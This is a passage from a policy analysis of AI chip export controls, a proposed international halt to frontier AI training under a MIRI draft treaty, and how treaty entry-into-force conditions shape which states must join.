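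These efforts had not succeeded by 4 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval they needed, had given it. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that toolmakers did win one concession, which is that the bill would require American permission to service restricted machines instead of banning the work outright. Congress had not released or passed the final text, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

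### Can pressure take the place of consent?

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that the United States has waited long enough for its allies. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast says that China cannot make its own chips without these chipmaking tools and probably won't be able to for years. Supporters also think it unfair that American toolmakers have given up servicing work that their Dutch and Japanese competitors still do.

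There is reason to think American pressure on allies would work. The House text would let Washington claim direct authority over allied countries' machines, restrict the use of American components in them, or cancel exemptions those countries now have. A company that defied the rules could lose access to American technology, pay fines and forfeit assets. ASML would find it hard to continue without American parts. But carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips on ASML's machines.

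The Dutch government objects first to extraterritorial measures, which a foreign ministry spokesperson called "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), a repost that draws on Politico and the Center for European Policy Analysis. The centre points out that Europe's main security problem is Russia, so European governments have less reason than Washington to give up sales to China. European lawmakers add that the United States wants to stop European machine sales to China while allowing some American firms to sell AI chips there. That complaint weakened somewhat when Nvidia stopped selling the H200, and it would weaken further if Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act.

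A second objection is that the bill would defeat its own purpose. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that cutting off sales would push Chinese firms to develop their own machines faster, and China's purchases help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. ASML has an obvious interest, since it could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). American toolmakers stand to lose as well, since Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned $19 billion in China in 2025.

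The growth of Chinese toolmaking since 2021 partly supports Dassen. It shows that Chinese buyers will turn to local suppliers, but not how much of the growth came from export controls and how much from Beijing's own drive for self-sufficiency. Chinese firms have made the least progress in lithography, where the bill would have the greatest effect. Selling China more foreign machines would give its toolmakers less reason to catch up, but it would also give its chipmakers more capacity in the meantime.

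A broad ban on selling DUV machines to China would be costly for countries with no part in the dispute. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs DUV machines to expand that production. The governments of countries that buy these chips would therefore have a reason to resist the ban.

American pressure could probably stop sales of new chipmaking machines even without Dutch consent, because ASML, the largest supplier, needs American parts and a large machine is hard to ship unnoticed. Servicing is much harder to stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and ChinaTalk expects those engineers to stay and work for someone else at higher pay. Chinese firms could supply some spare parts, including light sources, and unauthorised dealers already sell others. Some experts think the machines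 would stop within a year without their makers' help, but ChinaTalk doubts the plants would come to a halt. A lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times warns that a Chinese competitor could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

Dutch and Japanese officials could help by checking shipments of parts and transfers of technical data, which they can monitor better than US officials can. They would check more thoroughly if they had chosen the policy themselves, but their consent would not stop a Chinese engineer in Shanghai from changing employers.

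Opponents also say that Congress would weaken the president's bargaining position. Under existing law, he must seek comparable allied controls as far as possible, so he can accept a partial concession in exchange for something else. The House version would require controls with the same practical effect as American ones, so if the Dutch offered less, they would have to accept American control of the rest.

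### Smuggled chips

Smugglers need only one country with weak checks. If Malaysia inspects every shipment and Thailand does not, chips can go through Thailand. A coalition that relied on customs officers would need every possible transit state to join, and smugglers could start using new ones whenever it closed a route.

Even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests that the present controls leave wide gaps. Import records and investigations both point to Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened controls on China. Those imports also supplied data centres where Chinese firms could apparently rent computing power legally, so import figures alone do not measure smuggling. American authorities have been investigating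 a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) names as Megaspeed.

The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. This lets officials check a buyer before shipment, but someone must still track where the chips go afterwards. The Chip Security Act, another measure that congressional leaders have attached to the defence bill, would require location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for exported chips. Nvidia and other firms in an industry group had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since said it will require some of its cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can show where its processors are.

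Such tracking would make the coalition less dependent on transit states if smugglers cannot disable it. But the United States would still need local police or inspectors to look for missing chips.

### Rented chips

For several years Chinese firms could apparently rent advanced chips they could not legally buy. The United States had told cloud companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. The November 2026 rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), departs from that interpretation.

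The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much computing a set of chips can do, or about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among data centres they run as a single system. Operators already above the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. ByteDance's reported access to 36,000 processors in Malaysia would be far above the limit.

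There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show shoppers or social media users. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, and developers can use the same kinds of chip to train AI models. Somebody therefore has to check what the customer is doing with the chips, and the host state is well placed to demand access to the data centre and its records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

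Washington has also threatened host states directly. Under the rule, a country that tolerates evasion could face restrictions on its exports to the United States and further limits on its chip supply. F is in this position in the six-state example. The threat works best on a country that plans to keep building data centres. A country satisfied with the chips it has could accept losing future shipments, so its consent would matter more.

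The legal basis for this approach is uncertain. WilmerHale, another law firm, notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Bureau had earlier backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered some of these rentals. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access could settle the matter if Congress passes the defence bill with them included. If Congress leaves them out and a court rejects the Bureau's claim, the United States could still refuse to ship new chips, but Malaysia and other host countries would have to decide for themselves whether to deny Chinese customers access to the chips already there.

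## Who must join to halt frontier training worldwide?

A worldwide halt to frontier training needs the United States and China, and the longer the halt is meant to last, the more other states must join. Developers outside the agreement keep working, so the halt lasts only until the fastest of them reaches the point where the members stopped.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI Technical Governance Team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty for such a halt. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The team thinks ASI built with current methods could lead to human extinction and wants a halt that could last for decades.

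### How long until an outsider catches up

Let Lᵢ be the time that outsider i needs to reach the members' best models. The pause lasts

T = min(Lᵢ),

where the minimum covers every developer outside the agreement. A new member lengthens the pause only if it was the fastest outsider. If China trails the United States by seven months, a pause that includes every country except China lasts seven months.

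Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Measurements from 2026 support the first estimate. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months, and the Institute for Progress put the lag at six and a half. President Trump claimed in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the report gives no measurement to support this.

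Chinese developers may find it easier to catch up with American developers than to overtake them. Distilling American models could help them even after the Americans stopped training, but once they had caught up, they would have no better models to distill. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to ASI, so the catch-up time is not an estimate of how long a pause would delay ASI.

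The couple of years that China's membership would add is a much rougher guess. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a developer in a third country can download one and train it further instead of starting from its own best model. A South Korean or French company would still need chips and skilled engineers to go beyond the frontier.

### What the draft treaty would limit

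The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Post-training (further training of a finished model) has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP, because between 50 and 100 models had passed the main limit by mid-2025.

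The main limit is deliberately below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues want a margin because better algorithms will make models of a given size more capable.

Member states would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

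An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Other powerful states could join the Council later. Until then, a country such as France or India would have to let American and Chinese inspectors approve its companies' medium-sized training runs, but would have no vote on the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the treaty serves their interests.

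### Which states could break the limit

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, assuming the chips run at half their peak speed. On the same assumption, 1,000 H100s would need 12 days. ByteDance's reported 36,000 processors in Malaysia would need about eight hours if they are comparable to H100s.

The means to break the limit are therefore widespread. Going by Epoch AI's shares and Stanford's world total, countries other than the United States and China have about 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 3,000 clusters of 1,000. A training run just above the limit would break the treaty and might lead other members to stop complying, although it would not produce a frontier model.

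The number of states that could break a pause depends on where the compute limit is set. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. The proposals attach different rules to these thresholds, but the time needed to cross each one shows how many actors a government would have to watch.

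| Training compute | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | 4 months |

A low limit leaves a larger safety margin, but more states can break it. The table also shows a weakness in the MIRI draft. The draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could reach in about ten weeks.

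Large data centres are hard to hide, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find one with 1,000 chips. For clusters of that size, the coalition would need help from the host state's police and regulators.

### Better algorithms lengthen the list

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If C₀ is the compute needed today and g is the yearly improvement, the compute needed after t years is

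C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in 27 days instead of two years.

The estimate of 3 is an average, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The table shows the effect of an average rate of 10 instead of 3.

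| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP; 8 months on 16 H100s | 1.1 × 10²³; 81 days | 3.7 × 10²²; 27 days |
| 10 times | 10²³ FLOP; 73 days on 16 H100s | 10²²; 7 days | 10²¹; 18 hours |

At the slower rate, the compute needed would take 4.2 years to fall from the banned level to the level that needs no permission. At the faster rate, it would take two years.

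A fixed limit also becomes more permissive for members over time. At the slower rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. That is well above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. After three years of threefold improvement, the same protection would require monitoring anything more powerful than 0.6 of an H100 chip. Eventually the coalition would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

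The draft would therefore restrict research as well as training. It covers research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on improving AI chips and their manufacture. A division of the technical body would decide which projects governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members could not publish, teach or pay for banned research, even in another country. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more generally capable.

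Scher and colleagues think these restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, even at a private company. But nuclear secrecy mostly protected work that governments controlled, while much AI research is published openly.

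The restrictions give a coalition reason to include countries whose chips it does not need. If a university in a non-member state published a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, developers everywhere could use it. A state with many skilled researchers and few data centres could therefore undermine a long pause as much as a state with many data centres and few researchers. This matters much less for a six-month pause, because the compute needed would fall by less than half even at the slower rate.

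### Can the members hold back an outsider?

The usual objection to a pause is that a single outsider can undo it. If careful developers stop while reckless ones continue, the first ASI could come from a country that never signed. Governments that foresee this may refuse to join. The objection is particularly serious if one ASI could kill everyone, because the treaty would then fail even if it held back 190 states and missed only one.

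The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that outsiders can do little without chips. Members would stop selling outsiders chips and chipmaking machines, and would monitor the chips in their own data centres so that outsiders could not rent them for a banned run. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. Members could also refuse to import outsiders' AI services, while states that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses.

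If these measures failed, the draft would let members escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. It would apply the same measures to a member that left and then raced for ASI. A departing member would first have 12 months to help make its large clusters harmless.

Denial would work best against a country with few chips and little prospect of making its own. It cannot remove chips a country already has, so the MIRI team calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. The team expects most of them to agree because they depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both.

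The precedent Scher and colleagues use most is nuclear weapons, which only partly supports their case. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Although the world could tolerate those four exceptions, a halt to frontier training could not allow any if Scher and colleagues are right about ASI.

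The threat to seize or disable hardware is also hard to believe when made against a nuclear-armed state. If Russia, India or France had a large stock of chips and stayed out, the members might be unwilling to risk a war over a data centre. A long pause would probably need such a state as a member. The MIRI team also worries about researchers who move abroad to continue their work. It proposes making them liable to arrest and paying former AI developers to work on safer projects, but it cannot rule out that progress outside the coalition will eventually cancel the members' advantage in compute. It thinks a country with few chips would need many years to get that far.

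### Chip suppliers, with China inside

A pause needs the same chokepoint states as denying chips to China, but China would be a member and the coalition would deny chips to whoever stayed out. This would be easier in one respect, because the main weakness of the present controls is the growth of China's own chip industry. If China joined, outsiders could no longer get Huawei's chips or Chinese chipmaking machines. The MIRI team argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

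The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to cooperate, unless American law or joint American and Chinese pressure could control their firms without their governments' consent. These countries would have a lot to lose, because the research restrictions would stop ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix from improving products for AI chips, and the Executive Council could limit how many such chips the world makes each year. The Dutch already oppose the MATCH Act, which would require much less of them.

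The draft would also change who controls sales between members. Member states could normally sell each other AI chips, so most of the current American restrictions on chips for China would have to end. Sales of chipmaking machines would require the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States could still keep ASML's machines out of China, but China could also block their delivery to an American factory.

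Taiwan is a separate difficulty because China does not accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could open TSMC's factories to inspection without settling Taiwan's status.

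The next table lists these requirements by length of pause. The first two rows follow Scher and colleagues' estimates, and the other two are inferences from their argument.

| Intended length | Who has to take part | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about six months | United States | China has not yet caught up |
| Up to about two years | United States and China | No third country has caught up, if the estimate is right |
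| Several years | Also other states with strong developers or large data centres, and the main chip suppliers | Outsiders could train on existing chips or build up new stocks |
| Decades | Also nearly every state with skilled AI researchers | Better algorithms make small clusters sufficient |

Scher and colleagues would describe the later rows differently. They believe that the United States and China, if both were worried enough about ASI, could lead a coalition able to bring in other developers or suppress their work. On this view, the two countries could start without everyone's consent, provided they had enough power over the others to get it, or to manage without it, within a couple of years.

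### A pause that begins only if tests find danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let developers train above a compute threshold if public AI safety institutes examined their models during development. If an institute concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state responsible would have to make the developer pause. The paper says the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective, and would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

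Governments might find this easier to sign because it requires little of them until an institute finds something alarming. The United States would keep its lead for now, whereas under the MIRI draft it would give up that lead at once. But the catch-up problem returns as soon as the first developer pauses. Suppose an American model reaches the dangerous level first. Its developer stops, while Chinese developers continue for about seven months until their models reach the same level. If the Chinese institute applies the same standard, they stop there too, and the Americans lose their lead but do not fall behind.

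If the Chinese institute is more lenient, the Americans fall behind. A conditional treaty therefore depends more on the two countries trusting each other's tests than an unconditional treaty, under which inspectors mainly need to establish how much computing took place. Scholefield and colleagues noted in 2025 that China had no official safety institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The researchers also noted that an institute may be able to closely examine only models developed in its own country, so each side would have to accept the other's results.

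The tests also have limits. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A developer's model could also reach the dangerous level between two tests. Scher and colleagues prefer a limit on compute because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

Both treaties need the United States and China. The conditional one can go longer without other members, because a third country's absence matters only once its models approach the dangerous level. But that country would have to join before an institute ordered a halt, because afterwards it would know exactly how much it could gain by staying out.

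### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the United States nor China, the two necessary members, has agreed to a pause. Fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He argued that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead.

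Trump has a point that the leading country would lose more from a pause, because a pause freezes both countries at the same limit and the leader gives up its lead. But a long lead also makes a pause safer for the country that has it. If the United States really were 18 months ahead, it could stop alone for a year and still be in front.

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. A day earlier, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had told the same gathering that international frameworks were overdue.

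Xi has asked for more cooperation, but the reports do not show him asking for a halt. In July he called for shared rules and technical standards. In Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which relies on the Chinese foreign ministry. These statements are compatible with a pause, but equally with safety standards that let training continue.

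The US and Chinese governments have made some smaller agreements, including a channel for reporting AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. None of these agreements limits how much compute a developer may use.

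A few politicians have gone further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If China didn't do the same, the pause would last only until Chinese developers caught up.

### Could the companies agree instead?

Some pressure to slow down has come from inside the industry. In July 2026, AI company employees called for a slowdown in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

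An outsider takes longer to catch up if the coalition's members slow down than if they stop, because the members keep advancing. If they continue at a fraction r of their former speed and an outsider L months behind continues at full speed, the outsider catches up after L / (1 − r) months. With a lag of seven months, American companies working at half speed would stay ahead for 14 months. They would also make seven months' worth of progress in that time, which may be what a supporter of a pause wants to prevent.

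Companies could act sooner than governments because they would not have to ratify anything. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme among developers in which the results of dangerous-capability tests help decide whether work on a model may continue. But companies, like states, would need all their closest competitors to join. An agreement among all the leading American companies would last only until a Chinese company caught up, and one that left out an American leader might collapse immediately. Competition law could also make it hard for rivals to agree to limit what they develop.

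Companies that own computing power could do more than developers alone. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, could refuse to host training runs above a limit in any of their data centres, including those in other countries. Other owners would still have the remaining 29 percent, which is about 5 million H100-equivalents based on Stanford's world total, and 1,000 are enough to pass the MIRI limit in 12 days.

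No company can ban research by others, inspect a competitor's data centre without permission or stop a foreign government from starting its own project. Scher and colleagues conclude that ending the race would require every relevant company and government to take part. If American companies stopped while their government wanted to stay ahead, the government could pay other firms to continue and let them hire the engineers from the companies that stopped.

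## How many states must sign before an agreement takes effect?

A government may be willing to restrain its own AI developers only if its rivals do the same. Most treaties address this by binding no state until enough have ratified (given final legal consent). The clause that sets which states, or how many, must ratify is called the entry-into-force condition. Its drafters have to judge which states the treaty needs to achieve its aim. The treaty may never take effect if the condition is too strict, or may take effect without those states if it is too loose.

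### Naming the states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, cannot take effect until 180 days after all 44 states it names have ratified it (Article XIV, in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996).

The drafters chose the 44 states by listing every state that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament in June 1996, took part in its session that year and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of power or research reactors. The list therefore includes Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru as well as the nuclear powers.

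The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and is still not in force, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications. But China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, according to the online summary *Annex 2 States*. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, so nine of the 44 required ratifications are now missing.

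Seven of those nine states have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, almost certainly do. The list included the states that matter most to a test ban, but it also gave Colombia the same veto as the United States, even though a ban without Colombia would lose very little.

A treaty that needs many specific states to ratify it can easily fail to take effect, even when most of them are willing. If each of the 44 states had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, and each decided independently, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. With only two required states, it would be about 90 percent. This favours starting with the United States and China, as in the halt agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, although neither government is anywhere near 95 percent likely to agree to such a treaty.

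Article XIV lets the states that have ratified hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but it does not let them waive the condition. The CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration* (2025), written before that year's meeting, acknowledges that the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear".

### Setting a number or a share

Other agreements name no states. They start when enough members have joined, or when the members account for enough of whatever the agreement covers.

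| Agreement | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | In force on the planned date, 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | In force on 16 February 2005, seven years after its adoption |
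| Information Technology Agreement | Participants with about 90% of world trade in the products | First tariff cuts due on 1 July 1997 |
| WTO fisheries agreement | Two-thirds of the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | In force on 15 September 2025 |

The Montreal Protocol's condition, set out in UNEP's *Article 16*, suited its aim well. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of the chemicals released, so the ratifying states' share of consumption was a good guide to how much the treaty could achieve. The condition didn't give any named state a veto, and only a state or group with more than a third of consumption could have kept the treaty from taking effect.

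The Kyoto Protocol shows how requiring a minimum share of emissions can give one state a veto. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent, according to the protocol's own table, so when President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the other countries had 63.9 percent between them. That was only 8.9 points above the threshold, and Russia accounted for 17.4 percent, so the others could not reach 55 percent without it.

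Japan, with 8.5 percent of the emissions, could have stayed out if everyone else had joined. But Australia, with 2.1 percent, did not ratify until 2007, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. That cut the margin to 6.8 points, so Japan and Germany, which had 7.4 percent, both had to ratify. They did so in 2002. By March 2003 the treaty had 105 ratifications, nearly twice the required number, but they covered only 43.9 percent of the emissions, as *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003) reports.

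Russia was now in a strong bargaining position. President Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, warned that the treaty would doom the country to poverty. Physics Today's *Russia to ratify climate protocol* reported that the European Union had hinted at visa-free travel for Russians and support for Russia's entry into the WTO. Russia ratified in November 2004, and UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* reported that the treaty would bind 128 parties. The United States, the largest emitter among the industrialised countries, was not one of them. Ratification by countries producing 55 percent of the industrialised countries' emissions was enough to bring the treaty into force, but not to stop the world's emissions from growing.

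The Information Technology Agreement removed tariffs on goods such as computers, chips and chipmaking equipment. Under WTO rules, its participants had to offer the same low tariffs to WTO members that had not cut theirs, so they wanted few free riders. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) set the threshold at "approximately 90 per cent" of world trade in these goods and let participants consider going ahead if they fell somewhat short. The founders already accounted for well over 80 percent, so they needed only a few more participants. By December 1997 the agreement covered 93 percent of the trade, according to a statement in the Irish parliament's record (Oireachtas 1997), and the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* later put the share at about 97 percent. Negotiators used the 90 percent condition again when they extended the agreement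 to more products (WTO 2015).

Taiwan was among the founders, under its WTO name, which identifies it as a separate customs territory. A chip agreement built the same way could count TSMC's output without settling whether Taiwan is a state.

Counting members would be much less useful for an AI agreement. Export Compliance Daily's *WTO Fisheries Agreement Enters Into Force* (2025) reports that Brazil, Kenya, Tonga and Vietnam took the fisheries agreement over its threshold. Tonga counted as much as Brazil toward that total. Under the same rule, well over a hundred states could ratify an AI pause even if none of them had a frontier AI developer.

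### Why states accept a minimum

Economists have asked why countries that could benefit from others' efforts would agree to a minimum participation clause. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) built a three-stage game in which countries decide both the minimum and whether to join. They found that a coalition of some but not all countries forms, and that the minimum keeps it from breaking up.

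The earlier example, in which each contributing state gives up 10 and produces a benefit of 3 for every state, shows how a minimum number of members can keep states in a treaty. Suppose m of ten states contribute. Each member ends up with 3m − 10 and each outsider with 3m. Without a minimum, a member that leaves keeps 10 and loses only 3. But if the treaty needs m members and has exactly m, a member that leaves ends the treaty and gets nothing. A member then does better to stay whenever 3m − 10 is above zero, so m must be at least four.

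| Minimum number of members | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 14 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | No outsiders |

An extra member has no such reason to stay, because the treaty would survive without it. Membership therefore tends to stop at the minimum.

If all ten states want the treaty, they do best when it takes effect only once all ten have signed. But if one state doesn't care about the treaty's aim, this rule lets it block the other nine or demand something in return for signing. States must also believe that the treaty will be cancelled if one of them refuses. If nine have joined and the tenth refuses, the nine would still gain 17 each by going ahead, so the tenth may expect them to drop the rule and let it benefit without joining.

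There is less evidence on how real negotiators behave. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested such rules in economic experiments. It noted that almost all international environmental treaties require minimum participation, but that little was known about how well this requirement promotes cooperation.

The example also assumes that each state's contribution counts equally. This is roughly true of cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals, but not of a halt to frontier training, where seven willing states without chips are no substitute for one with a frontier developer.

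### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

A 2025 proposal would have middle powers begin an agreement against ASI without the United States or China. Middle powers are wealthy or influential countries that cannot match the two superpowers. The proposal argues that none of them can win a race to ASI or stop it alone. Each could ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respected its independence, a strategy the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". But the ally would have no control over whether the superpower built ASI safely.

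The agreement would pressure other countries to accept a separate system of limits and inspections, such as the one in the MIRI draft. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance which kinds of AI research were too dangerous and how to penalise countries that pursued them. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the research was as threatening as an imminent armed attack.

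All members would apply each penalty at the same time, so that a superpower could not easily single out one of them for retaliation. The agreement would bind them only once they represented at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. The proposers think a coalition of that size could form without a superpower and still put pressure on one. Until then, governments could show one another that they were willing to take part without bearing the economic costs of a trade war.

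The proposers expect the agreement to grow because each new member would make staying out more expensive. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other. They think this has to happen early, because a superpower might accept any economic loss for a few years if it believed that ASI was close and would give it a permanent advantage.

### Two groups that meet the 20 percent conditions

Both groups below meet the conditions, based on World Bank figures for 2024, when world GDP was about $111 trillion and world population was about 8.1 billion. The market group consists of large economies chosen to avoid the main chip suppliers. The chip group includes as many of those suppliers as possible.

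| | Market group | Chip group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Spain, United Kingdom | Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Share of world GDP | 22% | 22% |
| Share of world population | 29% | 23% |
| Chokepoint states | None | Netherlands (EUV machines), Germany (their optics), South Korea (memory) |

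Japan is not the only supplier of the tools it makes, but its cooperation would add to the chip group's control.

The market group would have almost no chips or chipmaking machines to withhold. Its strength is its customers, because it could cut American and Chinese AI companies off from about a fifth of the world economy. It might not be able to do this, however, because EU members make trade policy together and France, Italy and Spain could not easily ban foreign AI services on their own.

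The chip group could stop ASML from delivering new EUV machines to anyone, including TSMC. It could also cut off memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, which would hurt sooner, because every new AI chip needs memory while a factory can keep using the machines it has. Micron would still supply some memory from the United States. American companies would still have the chips they already own, and the United States could retaliate by withholding the American parts that ASML needs.

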